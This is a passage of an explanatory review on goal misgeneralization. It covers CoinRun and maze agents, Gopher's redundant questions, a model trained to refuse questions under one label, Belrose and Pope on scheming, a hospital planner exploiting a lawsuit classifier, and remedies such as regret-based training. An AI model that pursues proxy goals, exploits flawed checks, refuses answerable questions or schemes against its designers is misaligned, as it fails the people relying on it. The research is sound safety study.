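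A missing ability would also explain the result. In training, each attempt ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent had no reason to learn to stop at the wall or turn back. An agent that was heading for the wall but had never learned to stop would also have run through it, so all 114 cases fit this explanation as well as they fit "move right". Rajcic and Søgaard describe the related difficulty of telling one goal from a more narrowly specified one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

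### A goal or a copied pattern?

Gopher, the language model that produced the question "What's 6?", had neither an actor nor a critic. Its prompt contained the ten worked examples and also stated the intended behavior, which was to give the value of the expression once all variables were known. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three, and measured how likely it was to continue with a question or an answer.

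Gopher's replies could be explained by a goal of asking at least one question, or by a pattern copied from the examples, in which the first reply was always a question. Gopher did more than simply copy, because every example contained two questions, yet it generally asked one when there was one unknown and three when there were three. The rule "begin with a question, then go on asking until no unknowns are left" accounts for this without mentioning a purpose, and it predicts the same replies as the goal in every condition that Shah and colleagues tested.

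The supposed goal is also odd, because it consists only of asking the question. Gopher has essentially one way to do that, whereas the CoinRun agent uses varied moves to reach the end of the level.

Gopher's ability isn't entirely clear either. In one published exchange, it correctly asked for the value of u in 6 + u, learned that it was −4, and gave the answer as −4 instead of 2. But bad arithmetic doesn't explain the redundant questions, because Gopher correctly gave the value of 6 + 2 as 8 after the user had told it that 6 was 6.

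### How much tuning is quick?

Shah and colleagues call their test of capability provisional, and when they apply it to the flight assistant they admit that what counts as quick tuning is "a thorny question". The difficulty is clear with Gopher, whose only training for this task was the ten examples. Adding an eleventh, without unknowns, would be a tiny adjustment compared with the vast amount of text from which Gopher first learned language and arithmetic, but it would also increase the training for this task by a tenth and supply exactly the kind of example that was missing.

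Researchers use different tests for whether a model has an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats an ability as latent if a prompt or a direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. Shah and colleagues allow brief further training, so a model that needed it would have the ability by their standard but not by the stricter one.

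Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that what a model can reach depends on how people sample and evaluate its replies and on how much computing they are willing to use. If a model answers directly once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who reads one reply will almost certainly not see a direct answer, but reading 1,000 gives them a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

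The settings used in tuning matter just as much. Li and Liu analyze a common method that rewards good replies but penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior, with a penalty of strength β. For two replies a and b, the ideal result satisfies

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β,

where p is a reply's probability before tuning, q its probability afterwards and R its reward. Let a be the direct answer, with a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.001, and let b be a redundant question, with a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.999. With β = 0.2, the direct answer ends up with a probability of about 13%. With β = 0.1, it reaches about 96%. The same model could thus pass or fail the test depending on a number that the tester chose.

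Counting training examples is no more reliable. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before tuning, and that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about which rule to follow. They propose measuring how much usable information a model absorbs:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

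Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the average error on new examples after training. All errors are in bits. If the errors on five successive examples are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they sum to 5. If the final average is 0.2, then nL is 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the model has absorbed 5 − 1 = 4 bits.

A small total, in bits, would suggest that tuning brought out something the model already had. But Donoway and colleagues also show that some early gains come from learning the expected format of an answer rather than acquiring an ability. That distinction is in dispute for Gopher, because answering without asking first could be a matter of format. Someone would also have to decide how many bits count as a new ability.

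The available CoinRun experiments don't answer the question. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. trained additional agents with more varied coin positions. Their results show that such a network can learn to get the coin, but not how quickly the original agent would have learned it.

### The same questions under two labels

Barzdukas and colleagues avoided the tuning problem by testing a model on identical questions in two conditions. They put a label, A or B, in front of multiple-choice questions and trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After training on 1,500 transcripts, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

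The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 it had scored before any of this training. When the same questions were labeled B, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect when it used label B instead. Since only the label differed, the model can't have failed because it lacked the knowledge to answer.

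Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of two policies:

π(y | x) = w_Alice π_Alice(y | x) + w_Bob π_Bob(y | x),

where x is the question with its label, y is the reply, and the two weights add up to 1. On questions labeled A, Alice often earns the reward and Bob never does, so training pushes Alice's weight towards 1. Neither policy has to change. The model refuses questions labeled B because Alice always did. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also fell to zero on the label left out of the reinforcement learning. In a version with six labels and twenty characters, training on three labels brought accuracy on those to roughly 60% and left it at zero on the other three.

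This is strong evidence that a system can fail in new conditions without lacking the ability to succeed. But Barzdukas and colleagues caused the failure deliberately by teaching the model to refuse under one label or the other before reinforcement learning began. They don't expect their examples to closely resemble natural failures, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces such failures.

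Refusing to answer is also a poor example of competently pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task at which the failing system is nearly perfect, and refusing everything is trivial. The model therefore seems neither to lack an ability nor to have a wrong goal in any demanding sense. A variant of the experiment, in which each character gave the letter after the correct one (C when the answer was B), comes closer to competent pursuit of a wrong goal. To do this reliably, the model has to know the right answer. Training on one label again lowered accuracy on the other, but not to zero, which is expected if the model doesn't always know which answer to avoid.

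### When choosing a target takes skill

The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that propose targets and then evaluate them. In these agents, goals and abilities are harder to tell apart. In one test game, an agent has to cross a field of lava, find a sword and a shield, and defeat a monster. It plans by imagining intermediate situations as targets, some of which are impossible to reach. For instance, the agent can't drop the sword, so once it has picked the sword up, it can't return to a situation without it. In one planner, about 3% of the proposed targets could not occur in the game, and about 5% could occur but were out of reach.

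The remedy is an additional network that estimates how many steps away a target is, so the agent can reject targets it will never reach. This network must be trained on impossible targets as well as on situations the agent has experienced, or it may wrongly rate the impossible ones as promising. In tests with 20 training runs, agents with the additional network chose impossible targets less often and did better in unfamiliar levels.

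The experiments recorded impossible targets and success rates but did not separate goal failures from capability failures. The thesis therefore relies on reasoning about how the agents plan to claim that this one change reduces both.

These agents may not even have had a wrong goal. They were trying to defeat the monster throughout, and only their intermediate targets were bad. Choosing an impossible target is a lapse of skill when judged over the whole game, but it looks like pursuing a wrong goal if we consider only the few steps in which the agent heads for that target. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* describes the same kind of error in tool-using agents, which can turn a correct overall objective into the wrong local target at any level of a task. The CoinRun agent could be another case, if it runs to the end of the level because it expects to find the coin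 there.

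## Does describing an agent by its goal predict what it will do?

An agent's behavior may fit many goals, but describing its goal could still be useful if the description predicts what the agent will do next. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that thing predicts its decisions well. By this definition, a mouse that keeps turning towards cheese is goal-directed towards it, unlike one that wanders at random.

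Goal misgeneralization needs a stricter test because, on the first view, the same behavior can be described without mentioning a goal. The description "the agent pursues yellow objects" should predict something that "its network responds to yellow" does not. Mazes with colored objects are good for comparing the two descriptions because researchers can offer an agent any pair of objects and see which one it reaches.

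### One score for each object

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small random mazes. The color could be black, red or blue, and the shape a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Training histories varied, with some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

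Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They added the color green and two unfamiliar shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 attempts and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, or reached neither within 200 steps. Training to find a red cross does not determine whether an agent should prefer a green ring to a blue diamond, so the choices could have been haphazard.

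To find out whether they were, the researchers used Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players from the results of their games. Each agent got its own score V for every object. The predicted probability that it chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An agent has a 50% chance of choosing either of two options with equal scores. It has about a 76% chance of choosing an option that leads by 200 points, and about 91% if the lead is 400. The formula assumes that the agent's choices are highly consistent. If the odds are 3 to 1 that it chooses A over B, and 2 to 1 that it chooses B over C, then the odds that it chooses A over C must be 6 to 1. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

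Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would favor in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct, compared with about half for guessing. This is the best evidence so far that behavior outside training can have the kind of order we assume when we describe an agent by its goal.

On average, the objects scored below zero, which is the score for reaching nothing. An agent that "prefers" a green ring to a blue diamond may therefore rarely go to either.

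Brown and Young's data also allow a direct comparison with a description based on features. One description gives an agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects. A simpler one gives it a value for each of the ten colors and shapes, then adds the values of an object's color and shape, so that the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross. Brown and Young measured how far each description's predictions were from the agents' actual choices, with zero for a perfect match.

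| Description | Numbers needed per agent | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0 | 0.368 |
| A value for each color and shape | 10 | 0.125 |
| A value for each object | 24 | 0.092 |

Giving each object its own value predicts an agent's choices better than guessing does. Adding up values for each object's features achieves 88% of that improvement with fewer than half as many fitted numbers. Some of the remaining gap may come from the extra numbers, because both descriptions were tested on the same choices they were fitted to. On this evidence, an agent that seems to want a particular object is mostly responding to the object's color and shape.

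But the feature description also relies on the idea of a goal. It predicts which object the agent will *reach* in random mazes, where the route is different each time, by assuming that the agent will find its way there. Without that assumption, a list of feature values couldn't be used to predict whether the agent turns left or right. So although features explain which object the agent goes to in these mazes, describing it as going to an object at all uses the language of goals.

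### Why early goals persist

Brown and Young found that an agent's earlier training goals still affected what it valued after it trained on a new one, so its last goal alone didn't describe what it pursued. An agent that first learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent that had only learned to find a red cross did.

A method called *latent policy gradients* predicts how an agent will choose between objects it has never seen together. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten adjustable numbers, from which it calculates a value for every object. It then simulates training by adjusting those numbers to raise the value of the goal object until the simulated agent pursues it about as reliably as real agents do.

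In a simplified example, every feature starts with a value of 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and training stops once the goal object is worth 1. Training on a blue diamond raises the values of blue and diamond to 0.5 each. The table continues the calculation for agents that then train on a second goal.

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
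| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then blue cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue cross, then blue diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the old values remain because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third, a blue cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is blue. Training adds only another 0.5, so the value of blue increases and cross gains half as much as it would have in a new agent. The last two rows use the same goals in opposite orders and end with different values. Brown and Young observed all of these effects in their real agents. Early values persisted, shared features grew stronger and limited how much new ones gained, and the order of training affected the result when the two goals shared a feature.

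There is a geometrical way to see this. Many combinations of values make the goal object worth exactly 1. With two features they form a straight line, and with more features a flat surface. Training moves the agent's values to the nearest point on that surface, which mathematicians call a *projection*, and leaves everything else alone. A second goal has its own surface, and training projects the values again from wherever the first stage left them. In symbols, the ten numbers w change to

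w + ((1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ,

where φ lists the features of the goal object, φ·Sw is the object's current value, and 1/τ is the value at which training stops. The table S records how easily the network learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects the others. In the simplified example, S has no effect and 1/τ is 1. The formula describes training that runs until nothing changes, so it only approximates the simulation, which takes a fixed number of steps.

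A feature's *salience*, meaning how easily a network learns it, mattered a great deal. In the fitted model, cross has a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, only 1.6. If the values start at zero, a new agent trained on a red cross should place about two thirds of the value on the shape, while one trained on a red diamond should place less than half on it. As predicted, the real agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared little for diamonds. Describing the second agent's goal as "the red diamond" would not have predicted whether it would choose color or shape when it couldn't have both.

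The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young left out a quarter of the training histories and predicted those agents' choices, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.151 when they fitted the model to every agent. A version that considered only the last stage of training did clearly worse, with an error of 0.207. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real but small effect overall. Brown and Young tested only one type of network, only in mazes, and trained each agent with a single random seed.

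I think these results support both sides. The agents' choices are orderly enough to predict from their training, which supports describing agents by their goals. But the predictions come from tracking how features gain value, and Brown and Young compare the role of salience to shortcut learning. They also note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning, a theory of how animals learn to associate signals with food. That model uses only strengths of association to predict that a familiar signal will prevent an animal from learning much about a new one that accompanies it.

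### Yellow gems and red lines

Brown and Young's agents usually generalized by shape, but in the best-known earlier experiment, an agent seemed to generalize by color. Langosco and colleagues trained that agent to find a yellow line, and it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both objects were in random places, so location could not explain the choice as it had in CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues described the agent's apparent goal as reaching the yellow object. They acknowledged that other objectives might explain its behavior in their experiments, but considered it enough to show that one plausible proxy existed. This is enough to argue that training on the right reward didn't produce the intended goal, but not to predict what the agent will do. An agent that pursues yellow objects should choose a yellow gem over a green line, and many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek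 trained did not.

Their study involved more than 1,000 agents and over ten million test attempts. As described under the third view, they traced the choice to the color channel each agent had learned to use to find the yellow line, and that channel could change with the random seed. "Goes to whatever shows up in the green channel" predicts behavior better than "goes to yellow objects", but nobody would have thought of that goal without looking at how the network receives an image.

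The agents' skill also varied with color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved randomly. Some agents became less skilled when the line was blue. On black backgrounds, agents that preferred a red line to a green one also became less skilled, but agents with the opposite preference did not. If color can affect both where an agent goes and how well it gets there, the agent's goal and its skill are less separate than the standard description of goal misgeneralization suggests.

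Some agents fit no simple description. One preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which might mean that it chose by shape first and color second. Another did worse than random movement when choosing between two lines that each appeared in only one channel.

One of several explanations for the apparent conflict over color and shape is that Langosco and colleagues' agent couldn't always see the line. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. When they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so visibility can't be the whole explanation.

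The colors also differed between the studies. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green each used a separate channel.

Shape may also have played a part in the experiments that seemed to be about color. A green line and a yellow gem both show up in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel can see either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the line were the ones that relied on the green channel. If so, the channel explains why those agents could see the line, but something else, perhaps the line's shape, must explain why they preferred it to the gem.

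Shape does not always outweigh color in Brown and Young's own experiments either, since red outweighed diamond. Whether color or shape dominates depends on which color, which shape and how the image encodes them.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, had less success explaining their agents' choices. They used a simple environment in which they could tell the agent to pursue some goals but had no way to specify others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the surroundings act as unintended instructions, each triggering one of the goals. This would make the agents predictable in principle, but only to someone who knew the triggers, and the predictions would depend more on the triggers than on the goals.

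### Inside a maze-solving network

Distance from the cheese is one known trigger of this kind. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied tended to go to the cheese when it was nearby and otherwise towards the top right corner. Straight-line distance affected whether it went to the cheese even after they accounted for path length through the maze.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for the cause of this behavior. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the active spot moved when the cheese moved. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in the eleven channels with numbers recorded in another maze. They did this in 200 mazes, at the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner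 divide. The network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They then changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to mark a place where there was no cheese. The agent often went to the marked place and ignored the real cheese. The effect was partial and grew weaker far from the usual route to the corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese.

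This is good evidence for describing the agent by its goal. If the agent heads for wherever its network represents the cheese as being, a false signal about the cheese's location should send it along a new route to a new place, and it often did. A list of the agent's responses to what is on the screen would not predict this, because the screen hadn't changed.

The evidence that Mini and colleagues found the goal itself is weaker, although they call the channels goal representations. The channels contain the location of the cheese, which an agent would need to know whether it wanted the cheese or wanted to avoid it. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the presence of cheese changes the network's activity. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, apparently by hiding the cheese from the network, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there.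 Adding a similar signal for the corner strengthened the agent's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency. If a single signal controlled how strongly the agent pursued each goal, one would expect adding and subtracting it to have opposite effects.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid written as text. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. Recovering the map could help distinguish a wrong goal from a missing ability, because a bad move may be sensible given a mistaken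 map. But a probe shows only that the information is present, whereas changing the network's activity, as Mini and colleagues did, shows that it affects behavior.

In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of attempts, and about 97% of its moves were the best available. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its poor moves took it closer to the key, though some would have done so by chance. The stated goal therefore predicts nearly everything the model does, but most of its few poor moves are easier to predict from its tendency to move toward keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine both behavior and internal activity to learn what an agent is pursuing.

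### Is a goal only a summary of behavior?

One philosophical objection is that a goal can't explain behavior because it only summarizes it. Belrose and Pope (2024) make this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on whether AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to share their designers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They reject what they call *goal realism*, the view that a system has an underlying goal from which its behavior follows. They favor *goal reductionism*, the view that a system learns many rules of thumb that different situations activate, and that people may or may not choose to sum these up as a goal. A network that goes to the cheese when the cheese is near and to the corner otherwise fits this description well.

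Belrose and Pope argue that even an objective written explicitly into a system need not be its goal. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think that if the system considered more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean a surgical room constantly and never operate, rather than become cunning about avoiding lawsuits. One could object that never operating is quite an effective way to avoid lawsuits. But CoinRun provides a real example of their general point, since the critic assigned a high value to the end wall and the actor ran straight through it.

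Their other main example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are usually flies, a frog with either aim eats equally well, so natural selection cannot favor one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that there is no precise inner aim to select. Evolution and AI training only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to encounter.

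The frog's case closely resembles CoinRun, and it also suggests a reply. If someone flicked a small black pellet past the frog, "it aims at flies" and "it aims at black dots" would predict different behavior, just as "get the coin" and "reach the end" do once the coin has moved. Goal misgeneralization is a claim about what happens in such situations, and the definitions by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues refer only to behavior. Belrose and Pope even write in a footnote that a goal cannot change unless behavior changes in some possible scenario. Someone who accepts that can say an agent behaves as if it had the wrong goal without believing that a hidden goal causes the behavior.

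A description that summarizes behavior can still be useful for prediction. Brown and Young's scores summarize choices the agents had already made, and those scores predicted most of the choices the researchers had held back. One could also reply that goals are real internal mechanisms, and Mini and colleagues' experiments give that idea some support. Belrose and Pope concede that their case for putting behavior before goals is not airtight, since someone might identify goals with brain states. Belrose later called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who were not convinced by its main argument about probability.

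The objection is strongest against people who draw further conclusions from the word "goal" alone. Saying that an agent "wants red diamonds" suggests it would be less satisfied with a red ring, but how much less depends on salience, which has to be measured. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which learned patterns become more influential in different unfamiliar situations. For agents that look for colored shapes in small mazes, Brown and Young can now answer much of that question from the training history.

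## Do remedies for shortcuts also correct wrong goals?

If goal misgeneralization is just shortcut learning in an agent, remedies for shortcuts should also correct wrong goals. People who train classifiers can vary the data, concentrate on the examples the classifier gets wrong, have it flag unfamiliar inputs, or keep several explanations of the data instead of one. Researchers have tried a version of each on agents, mostly in CoinRun and small mazes.

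### A few coins in other places

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in only 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin to the end of the level, and larger shares helped more. The original agent had learned to cross unfamiliar levels by training on varied terrain, enemies and obstacles, but that variety wasn't enough to correct its goal.

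So a standard remedy for incompetence left the wrong goal in place, while breaking the spurious correlation largely corrected it. This supports the second view's claim that a wrong goal differs from incompetence. But it also suggests that wrong goals should be grouped with shortcuts, since training on a few pictures of cows on beaches should help a cow classifier in the same way.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later got coins anywhere in the level. In the maze experiment, by contrast, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had varied over quite a large region. A CoinRun agent could also have run right and looked for the coin only near the end, which would have worked in every training level. One possible reason it learned something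 better is that it sees only the part of the level around it, whereas the maze agent sees the whole maze and can easily tell where the corner is.

Both fixes were easy because the researchers knew what to vary. Moving the coin is the kind of intervention de Haan and colleagues use to define causes, and someone has to choose which variable to intervene on. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, even though it knows she would prefer a video call. To prevent this, its designers would have needed training examples from a pandemic, which few people would have thought to include in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to include the right variety of training data even for image classifiers, which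 have a much simpler task.

Sometimes the important situation arises only because the agent has become skilled. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that there were usually ten trees, the maximum, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. It got the experience it needed only by causing the failure. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back after the last one was gone, the agent still destroyed them all and could not recover.

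Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to identify what to vary in training. They trained an agent, a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was in or near the top right corner, and paused the training to show GPT-4 some of the agent's attempts. They explained that the mouse was supposed to get the cheese and asked how it might fail in other settings. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that the training did not separate the cheese from its location. But there were other suggestions too, and one published answer lists eight weaknesses, including irregular mazes and fake pieces of cheese. The researchers followed up only the one that earlier work had shown to matter, so the experiment doesn't show that someone without this knowledge would have chosen correctly.

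They then assumed that the designers could not add the new mazes to the training set. Instead, GPT-4 compared pairs of the agent's attempts in mazes with randomly placed cheese, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. In random mazes, it did better than an ordinary agent for seven of the cheese region sizes they tried, and about as well for three others. The new reward didn't help if the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training. This makes sense, because a penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere would never apply in those mazes.

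### Training on the worst levels

If informative levels are rare, training can also look for them and use them more often. In the approach that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, a program called an *adversary* chooses the training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. Let V(π; θ) be the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ under the true goal. The policy's *regret* in that level is

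G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A policy has zero regret if no other policy could do better in that level.

A level is *distinguishing* if a policy can be perfect for the proxy goal and still fall more than a chosen amount, C, short of the best possible reward under the true goal. It is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal. In the mouse maze, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and a level with the cheese down another passage is usually distinguishing.

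The first theorem, described under the first view, concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and training tolerates an average loss of α, it may return the corner-seeking mouse. By the same theorem, if a larger share β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, such a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and lose more than βC on average.

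The second theorem is about *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a policy comes within ε of that ideal, its average reward after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mixture of levels.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of mazes after deployment, and getting it earns a reward of 1. One mouse always goes to the corner and gets the cheese only when it is there. Another mouse looks for the cheese but is clumsy, and has a 3% chance of failing in any maze.

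| Mouse | Average reward in training | Average reward after deployment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks for the cheese but fails 3% of the time | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

If ordinary training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, the mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese counts as nearly optimal, while the clumsy mouse does not. Minimax regret ranks the clumsy mouse higher, because an adversary would test the corner-seeking mouse only in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where it gets no reward.

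The second theorem holds because the adversary could have chosen the mixture of levels after deployment, so the policy's regret there can't be larger than its worst-case regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in every one. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level.

This proof does not refer to a proxy goal. The same guarantee rules out a mouse that gets stuck in unfamiliar mazes, so minimax regret treats wrong goals and missing abilities alike. Researchers had already promoted this kind of training as a way to make agents more capable in new situations.

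Using regret instead of reward matters. Suppose some mazes have walls all around the cheese. An adversary that looked for the lowest reward could always choose one of these, where every mouse gets 0 and there is nothing to learn. The regret there is also 0, because no mouse could have done better. An adversary that looks for high regret would therefore choose a different maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case reward can produce a wrong goal when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

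They tested regret-based training in three gridworlds: the maze with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, where the proxy goal was to reach the dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training produced wrong goals until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of all levels in the first and third environments, and about 1% in the second. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, though they did not try smaller shares above zero.

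One kind of adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A more advanced kind also made small random changes to the stored levels. In the maze with the corner, training with either kind led to the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. The best version combined the second kind of adversary with exact calculations of regret, and it worked well in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

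Exact regret usually can't be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. A more realistic method estimates this as the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. In Keys and Chests, the estimate worked so poorly that training with the more advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate made its regret look too small in the levels it needed to train on.

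The proxy goal doesn't have to be specified in advance, but the adversary has to be able to reach levels that expose it. When no training level was distinguishing, the adversary could prevent a wrong goal only by creating distinguishing levels, for instance by moving the cheese. Someone still has to decide what can vary, but in the level editor instead of the training set.

### Worst groups of pictures

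Researchers use a similar approach for classifiers that rely on spurious correlations, such as the one that detects grass instead of cows but has a low average error. *Worst-group training* groups the pictures by correct label and background, and tries to reduce the error in the group where it is currently highest. The grass detector misclassifies every cow that isn't on grass, so judged by its worst group, it looks as bad as the corner-seeking mouse.

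This method requires someone to identify the background as the misleading feature and label it in each picture, but other methods don't. *Just Train Twice*, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, trains one classifier, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The adversary that replays high-regret levels applies nearly the same idea to reinforcement learning. Both depend on the training data including a few informative cases, and on correct feedback in those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their assumption of a reliable reward mirrors one in the work on classifiers.

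One new element is the comparison with the best possible result, which keeps the adversary from concentrating on impossible levels. Classifiers can need this too, because some groups may contain pictures too blurred for anyone to label reliably. The other new element is that the adversary can make new levels. A fixed collection of photographs doesn't allow this, although a good image generator could be used to do something similar. Both elements are useful for agents, but neither depends on the claim that the agent has a goal.

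### When should an agent ask for help?

Varied training can't cover every situation, so an agent might also learn to recognize unfamiliar ones and ask for help. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear work surface. If it later finds a vase there, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant, so someone has to tell it.

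Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained an ordinary agent with the coin at the end of each level, and an expert agent with the coin in random places. When the ordinary agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move. To decide when the agent should ask, they first tried five measures of how uncertain it was about its next move. Help improved its results with all five, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

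They then tried Deep SVDD, a standard detector that learns what familiar observations have in common and flags those that are too different. They applied it to the raw picture and, separately, to activity in the layer of the agent's network just before its decision. The version using network activity did better than the measures of uncertainty, but asking for help at random did about equally well. The researchers suspect that random requests worked because they often came early, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

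To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, using the test levels themselves. Both did far better than any earlier method. The controller given the picture asked for help in 11.4% of moments when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal activity asked in 6.1% of moments with a coin and 13.4% without one. It seemed to ask mainly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

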